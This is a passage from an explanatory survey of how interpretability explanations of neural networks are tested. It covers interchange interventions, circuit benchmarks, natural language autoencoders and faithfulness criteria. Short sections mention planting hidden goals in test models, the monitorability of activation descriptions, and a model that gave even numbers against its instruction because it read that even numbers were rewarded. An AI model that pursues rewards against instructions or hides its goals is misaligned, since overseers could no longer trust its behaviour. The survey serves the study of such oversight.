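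An *interchange intervention* tests the hypothesis by making the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. Take (1, 2, 3) as the *base* input and (4, 5, 6) as the *source*. In the algorithm, S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Putting the source's S into the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. In the network, researchers take the activation that they think stores S and copy its value from the source run into the base run. If the output changes from 6 to 12, the trial supports the hypothesis. Because 12 is not the correct sum for either input, the network's ability to add correctly would not by itself explain that output.

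One trial is still weak evidence. Suppose the network actually computes h1 = a and h2 = b + c, and then adds them. Copying h2 from the source gives 1 + 11 = 12, which is also what someone who believed that h2 stored a + b would predict. The two predictions match because each number in the source is 3 larger than in the base, so copying the sum of any two raises the output by 6. The Stanford AI Lab's own example avoids the problem by using (1, 3, 5) as the base. Copying a + b then gives 14, b + c gives 12, and a + c gives 13.

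*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same output after matching swaps:

accuracy = P[ network(base, with activations from source) = algorithm(base, with S from source) ].

The false claim about h2 scores 50% over the two trials just described. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score is just how often the network's answers match the algorithm's. A network can therefore answer every question correctly and still score poorly on interchange interventions, as the Stanford AI Lab notes from earlier experiments.

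Geiger and colleagues give the general condition that these trials check. Let τ be a map from the network's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω be a map from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm. For example, suppose a network computes h1 = a + b and h2 = c, and we set h1 to 9 in the base run on (1, 2, 3). The network ends with h1 = 9, h2 = 3 and an output of 12, which translates into S = 9, c = 3 and an output of 12. The translated intervention sets S to 9 in the algorithm, which gives the same values.

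The condition also rules out ambiguous manipulations like changing total cholesterol. If two interventions on the network both translate into "set S to 9" but produce different outputs, they can't both match the algorithm.

To build τ, researchers assign each of the algorithm's variables its own group of activations and ignore the rest of the network. They must also determine which activation values represent a given value of the variable, such as S = 9. Geiger and colleagues use ordinary runs for this, counting any values the group takes when a + b = 9 as S = 9. Values that no input produces have no translation, which is one reason to copy activations from real runs instead of choosing them freely. If two inputs with different sums produce the same activations in that group, no consistent translation exists and the hypothesis is false.

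In a small enough case, researchers can check every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for the second pair, and an output that compares the two. In one test, the base is (triangle, triangle) and (triangle, square), so the output is "false" because only the first pair matches. The first pair in the source is (square, triangle), which doesn't match. Copying the source's value for the first pair into the base should change the output to "true", because both variables are now "false". Three shapes give 81 inputs, and the network passed every test across the 6,561 combinations of a base and one source and the 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources.

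Nobody can check every swap in a language model, so researchers estimate interchange intervention accuracy from a sample. This accuracy is then a version of the general faithfulness score in which Π is the distribution over swaps, so it also depends on Π.

*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests the opposite prediction, that some swaps should make no difference. If h1 stores a + b, the output for (1, 2, 3) should remain 6 when researchers replace h1's value with its value from (0, 3, 8), where a + b is also 3. They also replace activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with values from random inputs. Geiger and colleagues point out that this method never intervenes on the algorithm itself. This means it doesn't test what happens when S takes a new value.

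### Distributed alignment search

So far each variable has had its own activations, but networks often mix variables together. Suppose the adding network stores S and c as

h1 = S + 2c, h2 = 2S − c, y = (3·h1 + h2) / 5.

The output is still S + c. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives h1 = 9 and h2 = 3, and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives h1 = 21 and h2 = 12. Copying only h1 from the source run into the base run changes the output to 13.2, and copying only h2 changes it to 7.8. Replacing S should give 12, so a researcher who tests one activation at a time would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent S.

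The variable is present, but in a different direction. The combination (h1 + 2·h2)/5 equals S, and (2·h1 − h2)/5 equals c. These directions are perpendicular, so one can change S without changing c. If one takes S = 9 from the source and c = 3 from the base, converting back to h1 and h2 gives h1 = 15, h2 = 15 and an output of 12.

*Distributed alignment search* learns the right directions from examples. It multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix Q that rotates it into new coordinates, swaps some of the coordinates, and rotates back:

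h_new = Q⁻¹ [ (I − D)·Q·h_base + D·Q·h_source ].

Here I is the identity matrix, and D has ones on its diagonal for the coordinates to swap and zeros everywhere else. For each of N training pairs, the algorithm supplies the answer a_k that the model should give after the swap. The search then adjusts Q to minimise

loss(Q) = −(1/N) Σ log p(a_k | x_k, h_new,k),

where x_k is the base input and p is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The model's own weights stay fixed. This is the form in Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, who also find that swapped vectors are often off-distribution. The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that the search has not seen.

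Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried this on several language models in *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), a set of standard tests for methods that look inside models. One task uses multiple-choice questions, such as what colour a box is when the prompt has said it is brown. The hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the correct option is the fourth in the base, labelled D, and the second in the source, labelled Q. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, the letter of the base's second option, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer Q.

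The table shows three variables in Llama-3.1. Each cell gives the interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What researchers swap | Position of the answer | Carried one in addition | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions (distributed alignment search) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Selected single activations | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
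| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| The whole vector | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

Distributed alignment search did best, but it is also the only method that constructs its directions by training on the quantity the benchmark measures. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this and treat its score as an upper reference point for methods that find features without that training. The other methods in the middle rows use the algorithm only to choose among existing features. The result for sparse autoencoders is more informative. Researchers train them specifically to separate concepts, but their features did no better overall than single activations.

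The position of the answer is the most convincing case. At the best layer, the model gave the predicted letter in 91% of swaps, even though that letter was often wrong for both questions. The "carried one" did much worse. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the algorithm carries a one. Nothing is carried in 30 + 47, so swapping in its carry value should change the first answer from 42 to 32. Llama-3.1 made such changes only some of the time, and the results for Gemma-2, a model with 2 billion parameters, were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues consider that the models may not add by carrying, or may store the carry in a form that no rotation can isolate. A low score therefore counts against the algorithm and map together, and doesn't show which of them is wrong.

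An obvious next step is to use a more flexible map. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition on the same benchmark. The only team to enter this part of it improved on the earlier results with low-dimensional and non-linear maps. Such gains need careful interpretation because, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough map can fit any algorithm to a network.

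### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

A circuit is a less detailed explanation because it may not specify what any of its components represents. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about ablation in general, which can show that a network uses a concept but not how.

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. Kevin Wang and colleagues did this in 2022 for a task in which GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". They used three criteria. F(C) is the model's average preference for the right name when only the circuit C is working, and F(M) is the same average for the whole model M.

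- A circuit is *faithful* if F(C) is close to F(M).
- It is *complete* if F(C without K) is close to F(M without K) for every set K of the circuit's components. The circuit should break in the same way as the model when someone damages both.
- It is *minimal* if every component makes a difference, at least once some set of the others is gone.

The second and third criteria matter because networks contain backups. Let h1 = h2 = h3 = x and y = max(h1, h2), so that the network never uses h3. With x = 1 and ablation to zero, three possible circuits give these results:

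| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | yes | no | yes |
| h1 and h2 | yes | yes | yes |
| h1, h2 and h3 | yes | yes | no |

The circuit with h1 alone correctly outputs 1. But when h1 is removed, that circuit outputs 0, while the full network still outputs 1 because h2 takes over. In the second circuit, removing h2 changes the output only if h1 is also removed, so h2 belongs there. Removing h3 never changes the output. Completeness is the hardest criterion to check, since a circuit of 20 components has more than a million subsets. Completeness might also distinguish Asiaee's 3-head circuit from the 13-head one, which had almost the same faithfulness score.

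Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness as a proportion:

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If m is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 with everything ablated, then f = 0.75.

They also point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want the parts that help with the task. Others want every part that affects it, including parts that push toward the wrong answer. If a circuit leaves out the harmful parts, f can exceed 1. A circuit with f = 1.5 does the task better than the model, which is good for the first goal and bad for the second. Mueller and colleagues therefore compute two scores by drawing up circuits of many sizes and averaging over k, the proportion of connections kept:

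performance ratio = ∫ f(C_k) dk, distance from the model = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

A higher ratio is better, and the best distance is 0. Circuit size replaces a separate test for minimality, because a method does well only if its small circuits work too.

But small circuits have little effect on these averages, because sizes below 10% of the connections make up only a tenth of the range. A method whose circuits restored nothing at 5% or less, and everything at 10% or more, would get a distance of about 0.075, compared with about 0.75 for a random choice of connections.

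The value that replaces an ablated activation also affects what the test measures. The benchmark takes this value from a paired input that calls for a different answer. Mueller and colleagues note that this pairing partly defines the task. If the paired sentence replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to distinguish the right name from a random name, rather than Mary from John.

### Planted circuits and benchmark rankings

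In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true circuit, so a benchmark can only check whether a proposed circuit reproduces the behaviour. One solution is to build a network with a known circuit. The Stanford AI Lab's post describes *interchange intervention training*, which trains a network on swapped activations as well as ordinary examples. The adding network, for example, would learn to answer 14 when someone copies S = 9 into its run on (1, 3, 5). In 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues used a stricter version of this training to create *InterpBench*, a collection of small networks with known circuits. Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network for the Mary and John task and included it in their benchmark.

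Most of the methods compared score each connection and keep the highest-scoring ones. Exact patching swaps one connection at a time and records the effect, which is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once from the slope of the output. EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations refine this by averaging the slope over several steps between the two inputs or their activations. A learned mask searches for a small set of connections that preserves the model's behaviour. Information flow routes use no interventions and keep a connection if the vectors at its two ends are similar.

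The last two methods in the table come from the competition that Arad and colleagues describe. The combined method averages the scores of three versions of EAP and a learned mask. The filtered method discards connections whose effect changes sign between samples of the data, and then selects a circuit by mathematical optimisation. The first three columns of numbers give the distance from the model, where lower is better. The last column gives the probability that a method ranks a connection in the planted circuit above one outside it, where higher is better and 0.5 is chance.

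| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP, ablating to the average | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
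| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Combined (2025) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Filtered (2025) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |

Mueller and colleagues judged EAP-IG-inputs the best method overall on the two faithfulness scores. But on the planted circuit it did no better than information flow routes, which were far worse at reproducing the behaviour of real models. Exact patching tied for the best result on GPT-2 Small but had the worst result on the planted circuit. EAP with ablation to the average was mediocre on the real models but came second on the planted circuit.

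Part of this disagreement comes from how the benchmark scores circuits in real models. It always ablates with values from paired inputs, which favours methods that used the same values to find the circuit. Those methods have no such advantage on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching scored poorly because they ran it on fewer examples and because it tests each connection separately, although several may act together. But too few examples would push its score on the planted circuit toward 0.5, and 0.28 is well below that, so something more systematic probably went wrong.

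The planted result comes from a single small network, and random rankings scored 0.44 on it when they should average 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths in that column are probably noise. The large reversals still suggest that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the mechanism that produced it.

The 2025 entries made modest improvements on real models. The combined method had the highest performance ratio on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, at 2.43, against 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. On average, its circuits favored the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did, so they do the task well but misrepresent how strongly the model favors its answer. The method's distance of 0.03 must come from different circuits, because a distance that small requires f to stay close to 1. Presumably the entrants kept the most helpful connections to raise the performance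 ratio, and the most influential ones, helpful or harmful, to lower the distance.

Neither new method is reliable across all tasks and models. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1, the filtered method got a distance of 0.45, while plain EAP did better with 0.09. A third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections, and got 0.02 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues report no planted-circuit score for any of the new entries, so it is unclear whether these methods are better at finding the mechanism or only at reproducing the behaviour.

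## Views that reject a single causal standard

Researchers who edit inputs, rewrite reviews or swap activations assume that a model's output has causes and that an explanation should identify them correctly. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) denies that a model's output has causes.

### Models as mathematical objects

On Buijsman's view, a model's outputs depend on its inputs but are not effects of them. Textbooks introduce a machine-learning system as a set of example pairs (x, y) and a procedure that fits a function f to them. A function is an abstract object, like a triangle, and nothing causes a triangle's angles to add up to 180 degrees. Buijsman accepts that running a model on a particular computer is a causal process, but he thinks people want to understand the function, not the electrical charges in one machine. He argues similarly that software in general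 is a specification that many machines can carry out. If a faulty chip makes one of them print the wrong answer, we say that the machine malfunctioned, not that the program has a different output.

Buijsman keeps most of Woodward's framework. "If the input had been x′, the output would have been y′" can still be true or false. Such statements are hard to interpret in pure mathematics, because 2 + 2 could not have been 5, so Buijsman borrows a theory that compares impossible situations by how similar they are to the actual one. For a trained model, one can test the statement by running the model on x′. Buijsman also removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions and finds that a change to a model's input can still meet all of them. Structural equations can therefore describe a model even if the dependence they record isn't causal.

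Without causes, however, it is harder to say why explanations run in one direction. We explain the output y = 2x + 1 by the input x, even though the equation can also be written x = (y − 1)/2. Some philosophers answer that many inputs can give the same output, so a change in the output does not determine how the input changed. Buijsman disagrees, partly because counterfactual explanations remove this ambiguity. Given a desired decision and a measure of distance, the software that generated Sara's loan explanation can return the single application nearest to hers that would get that decision.

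Buijsman's own answer is the order of execution. Suppose the program receives x = 3 and computes y = 7 from it. Changing x to 4 before the computation makes y equal 9, but changing y to 9 afterward leaves x at 3. Order alone isn't quite enough, since a program may compute one value before another without using the first to compute the second. But Buijsman also says that the program determines one value *using* another, which is exactly what a structural equation records.

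A defender of the causal standard can therefore accept much of Buijsman's argument. Overwriting y and finding x unchanged is a do-operation, and Buijsman is willing to take the direction of explanation from the causal links in running machines. He also grants that a real run gives the same answer as the abstract model if the code has no bugs and the hardware works. Under those conditions, every reference effect keeps its value. Changing the marital status in White and Garcez's example still raises the output by 0.31, whether this is called an effect or a dependence. Buijsman counts Woodward among the philosophers who have extended the manipulation account beyond causes.

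Buijsman's view makes a practical difference in two kinds of case. The first is an output caused by a bug or a hardware fault, which an investigator can't explain from the abstract model and must trace through the causal history of the machine. The second is an explanation of what no model could do, which Buijsman calls an explanation by constraint. His example is a theorem about fairness. Suppose half the people in group A have a disease and a fifth of those in group B do. A model correctly flags 80% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both groups. It then flags 45% of group A (40% + 5%) and 24% of group B (16% + 8%). If the error rates stay equal across the groups, the overall rates can match only if the model flags sick and healthy people equally often, which would make it useless. Intervening on one network can't establish this, because the result holds for every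 model. Execution order doesn't give such explanations a direction either, so Buijsman concludes that different explanations get their direction from different sources.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A more practical challenge comes from methods that check an explanation without changing the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that they developed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They train two copies of a language model. The *verbalizer* receives an activation from the original model and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* reads only this text and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average squared error

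L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose, for example, that an activation is a single number, equally likely to be 1 or 3. Always guessing the average, 2, gives a squared error of 1. Reconstructing the two values as 1.5 and 2.5 gives an error of 0.25, so the FVE is 0.75. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

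Anthropic's announcement, *natural language autoencoders*, defines a good explanation of an activation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. This standard is attractive because nobody needs to know in advance what the activation means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more careful, pointing out that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. To keep it readable, they first train both copies of the model on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from how it wrote after that first training.

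Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation accurately from a text description shows only that the text identifies the activation. They imagine a description that lists the apologetic words that activate a state, such as "sorry", and then interprets the state as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the interpretation with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

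The problem appears in the small network from earlier, where h1 and h2 both copy the input but only h1 affects the output. If the input is 2, the descriptions "h2 is 2, and it determines the output" and "h2 is 2, and it does not affect the output" both allow a perfect reconstruction of h2, although only the second is true.

Tests based on prediction have the same weakness. Researchers often score the label of a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature by how well it predicts activity on new text. As Šekrst and Geld note, a label can score well by describing something only correlated with what the feature does. They contrast this test with an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas activated before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model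 answered "Sacramento".

To test whether reconstruction depends on truth, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much the reconstruction got worse. Deleting true claims made it worse than deleting false ones did, but deleting false claims on a related topic also made it worse than deleting false claims on unrelated topics. Šekrst and Geld take the second result as a sign that the score depends on closeness to the right topic rather than on truth. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved, which supports their interpretation. The experiment tested only claims about the input text, so it can't show whether claims about the model's plans or beliefs are accurate.

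The draft paper *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports tests on one published autoencoder, using its reconstructor to judge which description best matched an activation. The correct description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations, but only 60.2% of comparisons against fluent versions of itself with a single claim made false.

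That second figure comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it may be no better than chance. The experiment also assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true. Since such descriptions often contain errors, some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result toward 50%. Even so, picking the right activation from a set of candidates is a poor guide to whether each claim about it is correct.

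One can defend reconstruction as an easy way to find hypotheses that interventions then test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this use. In one case, the description of an activation suggested that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the original activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another case, the model was asked for an odd number but also read that even numbers were rewarded, and it nearly always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and adding the difference in the same way produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did.

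Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the instructions, or a tendency toward one kind of answer, would respond to the change in the same way. This is a fair objection, but it also weakens their own claim that an intervention would immediately distinguish a true account of a state from a false one, because an intervention can only separate accounts that predict different results.

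Some who reject a single causal standard propose that researchers report claims that identify a model's state separately from claims about what that state does, and test a sample of the second kind by intervention. They also want more checking where mistakes would do more harm. When a description is scored by how well the model's activation can be reconstructed from it, researchers can edit one claim and reconstruct the activation again. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score gives that claim no support. If it changes, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation and see whether the model behaves as the claim implies. They warn that checking descriptions is hardest where people most want answers. Researchers can plant a hidden goal in a test model and check whether the descriptions reveal it, but nobody has an independent record of what is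 hidden in a model in public use.

### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, accept the model's behaviour as the standard but deny that it determines a single test. They consider two kinds of explanation: feature attributions and *rationales*, which are sets of features singled out as important. They express eight published criteria in one form,

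faithfulness = A over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω; s),

where s is the model's score for the output being explained. Each criterion makes three choices:

- The *comparisons* ν specify which changed inputs to try, and how often.
- The *assessment* ℓ specifies which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- The *aggregation* A specifies how to combine the assessments, usually by averaging.

The general intervention score, which uses Π and d, leaves open much the same choices. Three of the eight criteria are common enough to define in full. In these definitions, φ is a list of attributions, I is a random change to the input x, and R is a rationale.

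- *Infidelity* is E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²], the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict the change in the score. Lower is better.
- *Sufficiency* is s(x) − s(x with only R). Lower is better, because a good rationale should support the output by itself.
- *Comprehensiveness* is s(x) − s(x without R). Higher is better, because deleting a good rationale should weaken the output.

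These criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a review calls a film "terrible, awful and slow". A model assigns a negative verdict a probability of 0.2 if none of these words is present. It adds 0.6 if the review contains "terrible", "awful" or both, and 0.1 if it contains "slow", so the full review scores 0.9. Attribution A gives the three words their Shapley values, which are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Attribution B gives them 0, 0 and 0.1, which is how much the score falls when each word is deleted alone. If the rationale is the top word, it is "terrible" for A (or "awful", with the same results) and "slow" for B.

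| Criterion | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, deleting one word at a time | 0.06 | 0 | B |
| Sufficiency of the top word | 0.1 | 0.6 | A |
| Comprehensiveness of the top word | 0 | 0.1 | B |

"Terrible" alone is nearly enough to produce the verdict, but deleting it changes nothing because "awful" remains. The choice of comparisons can also reverse a ranking under a single criterion. If the infidelity test also deletes "terrible" and "awful" together, and all four deletions are equally likely, A scores 0.045 and B scores 0.09, so A is now better. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case with four features and three explanations in which a different explanation is best under each of the three criteria.

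Shanklin and colleagues think criteria for faithfulness might disagree because the shared idea of faithfulness is incomplete, rather than because researchers have rival ideas of it or measure one agreed quantity with different errors. Highlighting "terrible" might mean that this word is enough for the verdict, or that the verdict depends on it. The highlight doesn't show which, so one has to ask what the explanation is for.

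Shanklin and colleagues applied this idea to the notices that American lenders must send when they deny credit. A notice has to give the "principal reasons" for the denial, and these must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered. In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing these reasons. It groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues worked out which test of faithfulness this procedure implies and asked whether the law and the purpose of the notices justify its choices. They did not run an experiment with applicants.

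They find good reasons to use a reference profile close to the approval threshold. Applicants want to know why the lender rejected them instead of approving them, and such a profile shows where they fell short. One example in the official guidance also compares applicants with people at or just above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a more favourable one.

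Using Shapley values is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score (the log-odds of default), but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk score if only this is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
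| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, an applicant for whom both are bad gains nothing by correcting one, so the ranking gives neither factor any weight. The same problem arises with "terrible" and "awful" in the film review. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of ranking method open.

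From an interventionist point of view, the disagreement is about which question to ask. All eight criteria use the model's scores on changed inputs. In the film example, the scores for the eight subsets of the three words determine every number in the table. "Terrible" is nearly enough to produce the verdict on its own, but the verdict does not depend on it. Both statements are true, and they conflict only when one score has to represent both.

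This reply seems right but incomplete. The agreement on a standard results partly from Shanklin and colleagues' choice of criteria, which admit only tests that compare scores on inputs and exclude those that alter the model itself. The causal theory also doesn't determine which comparisons matter to a rejected applicant. Woodward's conditions rule out bad manipulations but leave many acceptable ones, and even different ways of removing the same word can give different results.

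### Usefulness for a task

If an explanation's purpose determines how to test it, one could go further and judge explanations by whether they help. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four kinds of explanation by what people want to do with them. *Diagnostic* explanations expose a model's inner workings, for example so that a developer can repair it. *Explication* makes an output understandable to someone. *Expectation* gives general rules about how the model behaves, and *role* explanations justify using the model in its social setting. Someone who asks why a model classified an image a certain way may want to know which parts of the image mattered, which helps them change the image, or how the training data led to such classifications, which helps them retrain the model.

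Yao takes this framework from Woodward, so it allows for different places to intervene but still treats explanation as causal. The difficulty arises when people judge explanations by their usefulness instead of their accuracy. Yao says that an explanation's accuracy can be assessed separately from whether it produces understanding, and simplified physics often teaches well without being exactly true. Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights are more worrying because they improved people's decisions while revealing nothing about why the model produced its output.

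Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measure usefulness directly, with tasks like those a model auditor would do. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, an open language model. In one set of tasks, Qwen had to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was much more accurate using the text alone. An auditor with access to the stronger model would have less use for the descriptions, even though they would be just as faithful.

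Descriptions can also become less useful while reconstruction improves. Scores for identifying a book's period rose early in training and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. The same happened on a test of whether the descriptions mentioned a mathematical technique that Qwen might have used to solve a problem. That test accepts any plausible technique, so a high score wouldn't show that Qwen had used the one named.

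Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tasks requires a causal answer. Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then a question with a wrong option marked. When Qwen gets the last question wrong, they remove the mark and check whether its answer changes. A second language model must then judge, from a description of Qwen's activation, whether the mark had influenced the answer. The answer key is therefore a reference effect, and the description is useful if it helps the second model get that effect right.

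Scores on this task stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the changes to the method raised them substantially. Bazzani and Mossing also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

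## Whether an altered model still shows how the normal one works

We can measure an intervention's effect correctly and still learn little about how the model normally works. An input or internal state is *off-distribution* if nothing like it arises in the model's normal operation, and the model's response to it can be arbitrary. The bank customer whose lowest balance exceeded their highest was obviously impossible, but off-distribution text, images and activations can be harder to spot.

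### Deleted words and pixels

Suppose a classifier labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, and someone deletes everything except "gorgeous seductive". If the classifier's confidence drops, the missing words may have mattered, or the classifier may respond unpredictably to two-word fragments. The same problem arises when researchers blank out pixels in an image.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced an early remedy called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). Researchers rank the pixels in each image by estimated importance, remove the highest-ranked ones, train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy. They repeat the training five times for each method and each amount of removal. Because the new model was trained on altered images, a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried useful information. In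 a test on artificial data, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the removals reached the informative ones.

But ROAR no longer tests the model that needed explaining. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that its results come from a series of retrained models, and so indicate how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. This matters when features are redundant, as in the earlier example of two coins that always match. The model f = x1 uses only the first coin and can't make its prediction without it, but a retrained model would use x2 and be just as accurate. ROAR would therefore rate the only feature the original model used as unimportant.

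Another weakness of ROAR is that it gives blurry heat maps higher scores, perhaps because neighbouring pixels are often redundant too. A blurry map removes whole patches, while a finely detailed one leaves nearby pixels from which a new model can learn. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found this bias in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, where they improved ROAR scores by processing heat maps in ways that could not add any information about the model. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For three methods, including Integrated Gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Smoothing the heat maps of a better-performing method raised its score to match the best method's.

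### ICE: random baselines and two kinds of removal

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE* (Intervention-Consistent Explanation), leave the model unchanged and add a comparison. They keep the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, and either delete the rest or replace them with tokens from other texts, a method they call *retrieval infill*. A filter excludes replacements that would give away the answer. They then calculate how much of the original prediction survives:

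retention = [s(altered text) − s(empty text)] / [s(full text) − s(empty text)],

where s is the model's score for its original answer. In their example, the film review scores 0.78, an empty text 0.50 and "gorgeous seductive" 0.72, so retention is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. They repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. If the highlighted tokens retain more than 46 of these sets, their *win rate* is 92%. Deletion damages the random texts too, so damage alone can't explain a high win rate. With infill, the review becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", retention falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

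Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using 500 examples from each dataset. The tasks were judging the sentiment of short film reviews, judging the sentiment of long ones, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (inference), and identifying the topic of news articles. The table gives win rates, in percent, for attributions based on the models' attention, with deletion first and infill second.

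| Model | Short reviews | Long reviews | Inference | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
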